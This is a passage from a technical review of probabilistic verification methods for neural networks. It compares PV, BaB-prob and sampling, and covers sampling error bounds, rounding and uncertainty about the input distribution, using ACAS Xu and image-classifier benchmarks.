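In each of these comparisons, the developers of the winning method ran the experiments or chose the settings. Wang and Tsiotras had to rewrite PROVEN because its code is not public. They also let PV process only four or eight boxes at a time, although it was designed to handle large batches in parallel and they had allowed 16,384 on the tiny networks. BaB-prob had the same restriction in most of the tests. Larger batches would hardly have helped PV on images, because even a 4,096-fold speedup would have allowed only twelve more rounds of halving every box, and an MNIST image has 784 inputs to split. Twelve more rounds might have made a difference on safenlp, which has 30 inputs.

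Li and colleagues tried 250 combinations of settings on ACAS Xu network 1-6, kept the best one, and then included that network in the test. Network 1-6 has the smallest gap of the nine networks tested. The results on the other eight are a fairer measure of the method.

The noise in the image experiments is very weak. If the ball of radius 0.02 that contains 99.7% of the MNIST noise is an ordinary Euclidean ball, the noise on each pixel has a standard deviation of about 0.0007 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is about a sixth of the step between neighbouring grey levels in a standard 8-bit image. For CIFAR-10 it is about a twentieth of a step. The low success rates on convolutional networks were therefore measured with noise too weak to see. They do not carry over to stronger noise, which makes more neurons unstable and loosens the linear bounds.

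Thirty images per network are enough to establish the large differences but not the small ones. The difference between a success rate of 97% and one of 100% is a single image. If a method decides 7 of 30 images, its success rate on similar images could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 42%. The images also came from the training set, and networks tend to be more confident on training images than on new ones.

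The networks are small by current standards. The largest fully connected networks have about ten million weights for MNIST and about thirteen million for CIFAR-10. BaB-prob decided 57% of the problems on this MNIST network and all of the problems on the CIFAR-10 one. Wang and Tsiotras left out competition models that did not fit in GPU memory or that contained unsupported layer types, so the success rates apply only to the remaining models.

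None of these experiments runs PV, BaB-prob and the regression-tree method on the same problems. *A Zonotopic Dempster-Shafer Approach to the Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks* (Goubault and Putot, 2024) reports a better trade-off between tightness and running time than related verifiers on examples including ACAS Xu, but it appeared before all three methods. In June 2026, Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues proposed another method with guaranteed bounds but left its implementation and benchmark tests to future work.

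## Whether a computed bound is a proof, and what it adds to sampling

BaB-prob's verdicts in these comparisons are statistical statements, not proofs. Wang and Tsiotras prove the algorithm sound assuming that it computes each branch's probability exactly. In their experiments, it estimates each probability from 100,000 random inputs, because exact integration can take too long for a high-dimensional Gaussian. They therefore give a confidence for each verdict, which exceeds 1 − 10⁻⁴ for over 99.5% of the problems BaB-prob decided.

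### How the sampling errors add up

BaB-prob returns TRUE when L̂, the sum of the estimated lower bounds of all branches, is at least η. Because of sampling noise, this can happen even when the true sum L is below η. Wang and Tsiotras limit the probability of this error with Bernstein's inequality, which bounds the probability that a sum of independent bounded variables exceeds its mean by a given amount. The bound is tighter when the variance is small.

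Take a branch with lower bound p_L. Each of its N samples adds 1/N to the estimate if it satisfies the branch's linear inequalities, which happens with probability p_L, and otherwise adds nothing. One such contribution has variance p_L(1 − p_L)/N². The samples of all branches together have variance V/N, where V is the sum of p_L(1 − p_L) over the branches. With ε = L̂ − η, Bernstein's inequality gives

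probability of error ≤ exp(−Nε²/(2V + 2ε/3)).

Suppose L̂ = 0.96 and η = 0.95, so that Nε² = 10. The result depends on how many branches share the 0.96, here in equal parts:

| Branches | V | Bound on the error probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.038 | 10⁻⁵² |
| 2 | 0.499 | 0.005% |
| 10 | 0.868 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.959 | 0.6% |

The error grows because each branch has its own samples. In a single batch, each input falls in only one branch, so an excess in one branch tends to come with a shortfall elsewhere. With independent batches, an excess in one branch does not make a shortfall in another more likely.

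The two-neuron example shows the same effect. Its three final branches have exact bounds, so sampling is the only source of error. If the estimates equal the true values of 0.500, 0.341 and 0.067, the formula bounds the error probability of the verdict TRUE at 0.08% for η = 0.90. Running one batch of 100,000 inputs through the network itself lowers this bound to 3 × 10⁻²⁰ if the share of positive outputs is the same.

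Sampling the branches can never do better than running the network on the same inputs. Suppose BaB-prob used one shared batch for every branch. By the soundness proof, an input can count towards the lower bound of at most one branch, and only if f is positive on that input. So L̂ cannot exceed the share of the batch on which f is positive, and by similar reasoning the estimated upper bound cannot fall below that share. Whenever the branch estimates settle whether the specification holds with the required probability, counting the inputs on which f is positive also settles it, by at least as wide a margin and without any splitting.

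### When the program stops

The reported confidence also relies on Bernstein's inequality, which assumes that the branches and samples are fixed in advance. BaB-prob does not meet this assumption, because it checks its estimates after every round. If they give an answer with a confidence below 1 − 10⁻⁴, it keeps running until the confidence reaches that level or time runs out. The error probabilities of repeated checks can add up, so 1,000 checks at 10⁻⁴ each could bring the total error probability to 10%. The actual figure is probably much lower, because consecutive estimates share most of their branches.

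The choice of branches may add a bias. BaB-prob splits the branch with the largest estimated gap between its bounds. If noise makes a branch's lower bound too high, its estimated gap is too small, so the program is less likely to split it and the overestimate stays in the total. Wang and Tsiotras do not discuss either effect. A simple remedy for both would be to draw new samples for the final set of branches and compute the confidence from these alone.

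The formula also requires the true V, for which Wang and Tsiotras substitute an estimate. This matters less because the estimate can be avoided. Each term p_L(1 − p_L) is at most p_L, so V is at most L. If L were below 0.95, V would be too, and setting V = 0.95 gives a valid bound without estimating any variance. For 1,000 branches, this hardly changes the result.

Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, give an inequality that applies to a single batch of network runs and uses the sample variance in place of the true variance. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes that this substitution widens the margin of error by a relatively small amount. If f is positive on 96% of 100,000 runs, the margin at confidence 1 − 10⁻⁴ grows from 0.0027 to 0.0030, so the batch shows at that confidence that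 f is positive with probability at least 0.957.

### Replacing the samples with integrals

None of this affects the theorem, and better integration could make the program match it more closely. Wang and Tsiotras mention dimension reduction as a way to speed up the exact calculation, since the dimension of a branch's integral depends on the branch's constraints as well as its inputs.

Numerical integration works well in a few dimensions. In higher dimensions, standard software for normal probabilities itself uses random points and returns an error estimate, not a guaranteed bound. One-dimensional formulas give guaranteed bounds, but these can be loose. For the wedge with probability 0.375 in the earlier example, they give only the bounds 0 and 0.5.

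PV and the method of Li and colleagues avoid this difficulty by using boxes. For Gaussian inputs, the one-dimensional factors come from the error function, which numerical libraries can evaluate to nearly full machine precision. Apart from rounding, the bounds from both methods are proofs.

### The missing 0.3% of the distribution

BaB-prob's linear bounds hold only on a bounded region. In the tests on tiny networks, Wang and Tsiotras cut the Gaussian off outside a ball that contains 99.7% of it. Let p′ be the probability that f is positive under this truncated distribution, and p the probability under the full Gaussian. Since nothing is known about f outside the ball,

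0.997p′ ≤ p ≤ 0.997p′ + 0.003.

A proof that p′ ≥ 0.95 therefore shows only that p ≥ 0.947. To guarantee 0.95 for the full Gaussian, the verifier has to prove p′ ≥ 0.9529. A refutation needs a much smaller margin, because p′ < 0.9498 is enough to show that p < 0.95.

A slightly larger ball is enough to reduce the loss for images. The length of a Gaussian vector with 784 components varies little, so increasing the radius by 5% raises the probability inside the ball from 99.7% to 99.9999%. With one input, the same improvement requires a 65% larger interval, which loosens the linear bounds much more.

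The box methods need no such correction. PV can start from an unbounded box. Li and colleagues start from a bounded one, but they count only boxes proved to satisfy the specification towards the lower bound and subtract only proved violations from the upper bound. This treats everything outside the starting box as undecided, so the bounds hold for the full Gaussian.

### Rounding

Computers round the result of almost every operation, so a correct algorithm can still produce a slightly wrong bound. Boetius and colleagues do not account for rounding errors in the box probabilities but say that their method can be extended to handle them.

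Rounding errors from adding up probabilities are easy to control. In single precision, adding a million box probabilities one after another could shift the total by up to 0.03. In double precision the limit is about 6 × 10⁻¹¹, and a tool could also round every step in the safe direction. Errors in the bounds on f are more serious, because a lower bound with the wrong sign makes PV count a whole box as safe.

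The deployed network also makes rounding errors. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) points out that verifiers described as sound are sound only for the full-precision model, and argues that this model is the wrong target. In floating-point arithmetic, the result can depend on the order of operations. For example, in double precision with downward rounding, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, but 1 when the subtraction is done first.

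Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested how much this matters in worst-case verification. The tested certifier multiplies the allowed perturbation radius by a bound on how fast the classifier's margin can change, and certifies an image if its margin is larger than the product. The certifier is formally verified and computes in exact arithmetic, but it assumes that the network does too.

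On three normally trained image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less. Murray also searched for counterexamples to the certificates of test images at the usual radii, from 0.141 to 0.3, and found none. Murray then altered the networks by adding a huge constant to every neuron of the last hidden layer and subtracting its effect in the output layer. The two changes almost cancel in exact arithmetic but leave large rounding errors in single precision, and the search refuted 24, 204 and 370 certificates on the three altered networks. The altered MNIST network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before.

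Murray's own certifier bounds the rounding error and requires the margin to exceed it. This requirement reduces the share of certified images from 95.74% to 95.50% on the unaltered MNIST network and from 46.12% to 18.90% on CIFAR-10. Using measurements from a double-precision run of the network raises the CIFAR-10 share to 32.95%.

The same idea would work for probabilistic verification. If rounding changes the margin by at most Δ on every input in D, a verifier can prove P(f(X) > Δ and X ∈ D) ≥ η instead. Δ has to hold for the deployed network, which computes its output scores separately, not for the folded network. In the two-neuron example, Δ = 10⁻⁶ lowers the probability by about 5 × 10⁻⁸. The drop would be much larger for a network like Murray's altered ones.

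Direct sampling automatically includes these rounding errors if the test runs the deployed program on the deployed hardware. In this respect, its result is closer to what a user needs than a proof about exact arithmetic.

### Moderate probabilities favour sampling

Boetius and colleagues compared PV with ε-ProVe, whose upper limit on the violation rate includes any inputs it could not assign to a safe region. Counting failures directly is much more efficient. The last column of the table gives the 99.9% confidence interval that a million runs would give, using Maurer and Pontil's inequality and assuming that the observed failure rate equals the true rate.

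| ACAS Xu network | Exact violation rate | PV after one hour | One million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 1.43% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.38% to 1.48% |
| 4,9 | 0.15% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.13% to 0.17% |
| 5,8 | 2.20% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.14% to 2.26% |

A million runs of such a small network take about 13 billion multiplications, which an ordinary processor can do in seconds. For the rocket lander, the regression-tree method left gaps of up to 0.65, whereas 100,000 runs give an interval no wider than 0.013 at 99.9% confidence.

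The number of runs also grows slowly as the required confidence rises. It is proportional to ln(1/δ), where δ is the allowed error probability, so lowering δ from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹² only triples it. At that level, a software bug is far more likely to cause a wrong verdict than an unlucky sample. Provable methods can have bugs too, as the incorrect results in the 2026 verification competition showed.

So at η = 0.95, certainty adds little to the answer itself. But unlike a simple count of samples, PV's boxes show which inputs are safe and which are unsafe.

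### Very small failure rates

The case for provable bounds is stronger when failures must be extremely rare, because a black-box test needs about ln(1/δ)/q runs without a failure to show that the failure probability is below q. Suppose a graphics card performs 4 trillion multiplications per second, about a tenth of an RTX 4090's peak speed. Leaving aside the time to generate the inputs, the test takes this long at δ = 10⁻⁴:

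| Failure probability to rule out | Runs | ACAS Xu, 13,000 weights | MNIST, 10 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 9.2 million | 0.03 seconds | 23 seconds |
| 10⁻⁹ | 9.2 billion | 30 seconds | 6 hours |
| 10⁻¹² | 9.2 trillion | 8 hours | 9 months |

Sampling therefore remains practical for small networks at much lower failure rates than those in the published benchmarks. It becomes impractical sooner if each run is slow. In the aircraft taxiing example, 381 simulated runs took two hours, so 9.2 million would take more than five years. But the provable methods described here analyse a network, not a whole simulation with a camera and an aircraft.

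A provable method can be far quicker than sampling when the failure region has a simple shape. In the multilevel-splitting example, the rare failure f(x) < −11 happens when x > 5. PV's rules cut the line at 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 6 and 5. After these seven cuts, PV has proved that the probability of failure is at most 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. The plain sampling estimate needed about 350 million runs. The example is favorable to PV because one of the cuts happens to fall exactly on the boundary.

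With more inputs, a proof at q = 10⁻⁹ still has to settle all but a billionth of the probability, and splitting boxes along a complicated boundary is too slow for this. The proof is feasible if the network is safe throughout a region that contains almost all of the noise, but then a worst-case verifier can also produce it. Some of PV's successes on images may be such cases. If its starting box enclosed the ball of radius 0.02, each side was about 30 standard deviations from the clean image. Proving the specification on that box would bound the failure probability far below 10⁻⁹.

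Published experiments provide little evidence about failures this rare. Most test far more common ones. ProbStar computed a tiny violation probability for an ACAS Xu network, but direct sampling contradicted it.

An experiment to settle the dispute would compare PV, the regression-tree method and BaB-prob with guaranteed integrals against direct sampling, rare-event sampling and a worst-case verifier run on a region that excludes less than the allowed failure probability. All methods would get the same networks, untruncated distribution and computing budget, with allowed failure probabilities of 10⁻³, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹². Some of the networks should contain planted failures of known probability, including isolated ones that cannot be detected from nearby outputs. A few extra ReLU neurons can create such failures. The provable probabilistic methods would be worth using if they correctly decided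 problems that neither sampling nor the worst-case verifier could decide within the budget.

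## Where the input distribution comes from, and what happens if it is wrong

Even an exact value of P(f(X) > 0) is correct only for the distribution that the user assigned to X. Wang and Tsiotras make this explicit in their definition, which refers to a "prescribed input distribution". Soundness covers only the calculation from that distribution, so if the distribution is wrong, a sound verifier's result may not hold for the inputs the network actually receives.

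### What the usual choices can justify

A Gaussian is a reasonable model of sensor noise when many small independent disturbances add up, because such sums are approximately Gaussian. The approximation is best near the mean and can be poor in the tails. Independent noise on each pixel is a poor model of rain, glare or a dirty lens, which change many pixels together.

In some benchmarks the Gaussian does not represent noise. For ACAS Xu, Tran's group centred a Gaussian on the region that a safety property covers, with a standard deviation of one sixth of the region's width in each input. *Probabilistic verification of neural networks*, a seminar talk by Goubault, Putot and Pifarré-Esquerda, reuses this distribution. The probability that all five inputs fall in the middle third of their ranges is then about 15%, compared with 0.4% under a uniform distribution. The distribution is not based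 on flight records, so the results are not failure rates per flight.

Under a uniform distribution over a box, the probability of a violation is the fraction of the box's volume where the network violates the specification. The 0.15% violation rate for ACAS Xu network 4,9 is such a fraction. It can be used to compare networks on the same box, but it equals the share of encounters that are dangerous only if encounters are spread evenly over the box. It also depends on the scale used for the inputs, such as linear or logarithmic. Suppose a distance ranges from 1 to 100 kilometres and a network fails below 10. The failure probability is 9% if the distance is uniformly distributed and 50% if its logarithm is.

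A volume share can still give an upper bound on the real failure rate if the user knows how uneven the real inputs can be. If their density is nowhere more than K times the uniform density, the real probability of any region is at most K times its share of the volume. With K = 10, the share of 0.15% means that the real failure rate is at most 1.5%.

A Bayesian network fitted to data matches real inputs more closely because it can represent the dependence between them. Boetius and colleagues fitted one to census records with eight variables, including sex, age, education and weekly working hours. Fairness checks need this dependence. If sex were independent of the other variables, any neural network that does not use sex would approve men and women at the same rate. In the earlier hiring example, the ratio is 0.48 only because the input distribution gives the protected group worse college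 ranks. Without that link, the same program would have a ratio of 1.

The fitted model supports conclusions about the population in the records, to the extent that it fits that population well. Applicants for a particular job may differ from that population, and the population changes over time. PV's guarantees do not cover errors in the fit.

Sampling methods can skip fitting a distribution because they need only draws from it, not a formula for it. If the test inputs are independent records from actual use, counting failures gives a guarantee for that source of inputs. But each run needs its own record, so checking a failure rate near 10⁻⁶ takes millions of records.

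### A small shift that reverses the verdict

In the two-neuron example, f(x) is positive exactly when x < 4/3. Suppose the sensor has a small bias, so that X has mean 0.1 instead of 0. Then

P(f(X) > 0) = Φ(4/3 − 0.1) ≈ 0.891.

The statement at η = 0.90 was true because the specification held with probability 0.909, but it is now false. A shift of 0.052 in the mean would have been enough to make it false. Estimating the mean to within 0.052 with 95% confidence takes about 1,400 independent measurements.

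One safeguard is to prove more than the requirement. The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

Let P be the assumed distribution, Q the true one, and A the event that f is positive. If TV(P, Q) ≤ τ and the verifier proves P(A) ≥ η + τ, then

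Q(A) ≥ P(A) − τ ≥ η.

By the same argument, P(A) < η − τ refutes the claim under Q.

For the shift from 0 to 0.1, the two distributions differ most on the event x < 0.05, where the assumed density is higher. This event has probability 0.520 under the assumed distribution and 0.480 under the shifted one, so τ is about 0.04. With the safeguard, a claim at η = 0.90 requires at least 0.94, which the example does not reach. The refutation at η = 0.95 still holds, because 0.909 is below 0.95 − 0.04 = 0.91.

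The margin is more than twice the actual loss of 0.018 because it has to cover every event, not only this one. It can become useless when there are many inputs. If each of 784 independent pixels shifts by a tenth of its standard deviation, τ is 2Φ(1.4) − 1 ≈ 0.84, and η + τ exceeds 1 for any realistic threshold η.

Some shifts of this size are that harmful. In the earlier example of a linear margin with weights of 1 or −1, a margin of 46σ on the clean image gave a probability of 0.95. If every pixel shifts in the direction that lowers the margin, the margin falls by 78σ and the probability drops to 0.12. If every pixel brightens by the same amount instead, and half the weights are positive, the margin doesn't change. The total variation distance is 0.84 in both cases.

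The user also needs to justify the value of τ. For continuous inputs, a finite sample cannot show that τ is small without further assumptions, because the true distribution could differ from the assumed one between the observed points.

Recalculating the probability under several plausible distributions is often more useful. This takes little computation with PV, because whether a box is safe depends only on the network. The seven cuts in the two-neuron example showed that f is positive below 1.3125 and negative above 1.375. With the mean at 0.1, the same boxes give bounds of 0.887 and 0.899. Both are below η = 0.90, so they refute the statement without the network having to be analyzed again.

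### Rare failures depend on the tails

The rare failures for which provable bounds are most useful are also the most sensitive to the assumed distribution. Take the failure f(x) < −11 from the discussion of multilevel splitting, which happens when x > 5:

| True distribution of X | P(f(X) > 0) | P(f(X) < −11) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 0.909 | 0.00000029 |
| Mean 0.1 instead of 0 | 0.891 | 0.00000048 |
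| Standard deviation 1.1 instead of 1 | 0.887 | 0.0000027 |
| Standard deviation 10 in 1% of readings | 0.905 | 0.0031 |

The last row could describe a sensor that malfunctions in one reading in a hundred. The resulting input distribution is within a total variation distance of less than 0.01 from the assumed one, and the statement at η = 0.90 stays true, but the rare failure becomes more than 10,000 times as likely. A total variation margin cannot account for this change, since a guarantee of 0.999999 would need τ below 10⁻⁶. A proof that failures are rarer than one in a billion therefore depends on reliable evidence about inputs that occur once in a billion draws.

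### Guarantees for a whole set of distributions

A user can specify a set of distributions instead of one and require the guarantee to hold for every distribution in the set. Berrada and colleagues define their verification problem this way because the exact noise distribution is usually unknown.

*Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) extends the semidefinite programs of Fazlyab and colleagues to the set of all distributions with a given mean and covariance. CVaR, or conditional value-at-risk, is the average loss in the worst share ε of cases. If the loss is positive for violations, keeping the CVaR at or below 0 for every distribution in the set limits the probability of a violation to ε. With a higher probability of violation, all of the worst cases would have a positive loss, and so would their average. The CVaR constraint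 also limits how severe the violations can be, because a few very large losses would raise the average above 0.

In the two-neuron example, x − 4/3 can serve as the loss. For mean 0 and variance 1, the condition holds down to ε = 0.36, which guarantees a probability of 0.64. No method could guarantee more from the mean and variance alone, because X might equal 4/3 with probability 0.36 and −3/4 otherwise. Without the normal assumption, the guaranteed probability is 0.27 lower. The mean and covariance still have to be correct, so the guarantee does not cover the shift to 0.1. Kishida recommends choosing ε to account for uncertainty in both and checking the result on held-out data.

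Probability boxes, or p-boxes, can represent an uncertain mean. A p-box sets a lower and an upper limit on P(X ≤ x) for every x. If X is normal with standard deviation 1 and a mean anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, the limits are Φ(x − 0.1) and Φ(x + 0.1). At x = 4/3, these limits give bounds of 0.891 and 0.924 on P(f(X) > 0), compared with 0.869 and 0.949 from the total variation margin. The bounds also hold for any non-normal distribution that stays within the limits.

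To propagate a p-box through a network, Goubault and colleagues approximate it by an interval Dempster–Shafer structure. This is a finite list of intervals with a probability for each, which leaves open how the probability is spread within an interval. In June 2026, Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues generalised the method to interval belief structures, in which the probability of each interval is itself a range. For the uncertain mean, such a structure could look like this:

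| Interval | Probability | f(x) |
|---|---|---|
| x below 0 | 0.460 to 0.540 | positive |
| 0 to 1 | 0.325 to 0.356 | positive |
| 1 to 1.5 | 0.081 to 0.103 | changes sign |
| x above 1.5 | 0.055 to 0.081 | negative |

Adding the smallest probabilities of the two safe intervals gives a lower bound of 0.785. Since the probabilities add up to 1, subtracting the largest probabilities of the other two intervals from 1 gives a better bound, 1 − 0.103 − 0.081 = 0.816. The upper bound is 1 − 0.055 = 0.945. Finer intervals would bring the bounds close to 0.891 and 0.924.

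### When the dependence between inputs is uncertain

With several inputs, the user also has to specify how they depend on each other. The earlier function f(x) = 2 − x1 − x2 is positive with probability 0.921 for independent standard normal inputs. If the inputs are jointly normal, a correlation of 0.22 lowers this probability below 0.90. If nothing is known about their dependence, the guaranteed probability falls to 0.683. A violation requires x1 ≥ 1 or x2 ≥ 1, each of which has probability 0.159, so a violation has probability at most 0.317, and some joint distributions reach this limit.

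A copula describes the dependence separately from the individual distributions. It is a function C with

P(X1 ≤ x1 and X2 ≤ x2) = C(F1(x1), F2(x2)),

where F1 and F2 are the cumulative distribution functions of the two inputs. For independent inputs, C(u, v) = uv. An imprecise copula gives a lower and an upper limit for C instead of a single function.

Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues combine an interval belief structure for each input with an imprecise copula. Each combination of one interval per input forms a cell. For two inputs, let the cell run from a to b on the scale of F1 and from c to d on the scale of F2. Its probability is

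C(b, d) − C(a, d) − C(b, c) + C(a, c).

The lower bound uses the lower limit of C in the terms with a plus sign and the upper limit in those with a minus sign. The upper bound does the reverse. When the values of F1 and F2 are also uncertain, the method uses the smallest possible cell for the lower bound and the largest for the upper.

A linear layer then adds up the intervals of each cell, and the method records which cells contribute to which output intervals. It uses this record to compute limits on the copula of the next layer. A ReLU replaces the negative part of each interval with 0, and the method merges all intervals that contain 0 or negative numbers. After the last layer, the remaining intervals give bounds on the probability that the specification holds. These bounds are valid for every input distribution compatible with the user's limits.

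The paper contains no implementation, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of neurons per layer. The number of intervals also multiplies at each linear layer. For example, a sum of five inputs with 100 intervals each has ten billion combinations.

Goubault and colleagues did implement an earlier version, which allows imprecise distributions for the individual inputs but requires a known copula. They tested it on a small ReLU network with two independent inputs, one ranging from −2 to 2 and the other from −1 to 1. The table gives their bounds on the probability that the network's second output is at least 2, using 1,000 intervals per input. A zonotope is a symmetric shape with flat faces that preserves linear relationships between neurons.

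| Method | Uniform inputs | Truncated normal inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals without a copula | 0.062 to 0.502 | 0.003 to 0.182 |
| Intervals with a copula | 0.248 to 0.252 | 0.064 to 0.093 |
| Zonotopes | 0.250 to 0.251 | 0.066 to 0.067 |

The copula helps even when the inputs are independent, because neurons that share inputs depend on each other. The choice of distribution also affects the probabilities in the table. The event happens exactly when the first input is at least 1, which is nearly four times as likely under the uniform distribution as under the normal one.

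### Attackers and random hazards

Advocates of worst-case verification object that an attacker does not draw inputs from the assumed distribution. Someone who always submits x = 2 to the two-neuron network makes it fail every time, whatever probability a verifier has proved. The total variation distance between this attack and the normal distribution is 1, so no margin covers it. A set of distributions covers it only if the set includes distributions that put all their probability on a single input. If the set contains every such distribution on a region D, a guarantee with any positive η requires f to be positive on all of D, which is the condition that worst-case verification checks.

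But some hazards are random. Berrada and colleagues give the examples of sensor noise and pedestrians near a self-driving car, where the aim is to keep the probability of a collision small. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) also gives sensor noise as a reason for worst-case robustness proofs, which cover small perturbations whatever their cause. That is an advantage when the proof succeeds, but a counterexample does not show how often noise would cause a failure.

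We can use violation rates to rank networks that fail the same worst-case check, even if the real inputs are not quite uniform. For example, Boetius and colleagues tested ACAS Xu networks, one of which had a violation rate of 0.15% under uniform inputs and another 2.20%. The first still violates the specification less often as long as the real density stays between 1/3.8 and 3.8 times the uniform density throughout the input box.

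An attack and random noise can also occur together. Goubault and colleagues mention a sensor whose reading is the sum of an unknown value from a fixed range and a random error. A p-box can represent such an input. If the input of the two-neuron network is the sum of a standard normal value and an attacker's shift of up to 0.1 in either direction, f is still positive with probability at least 0.891.
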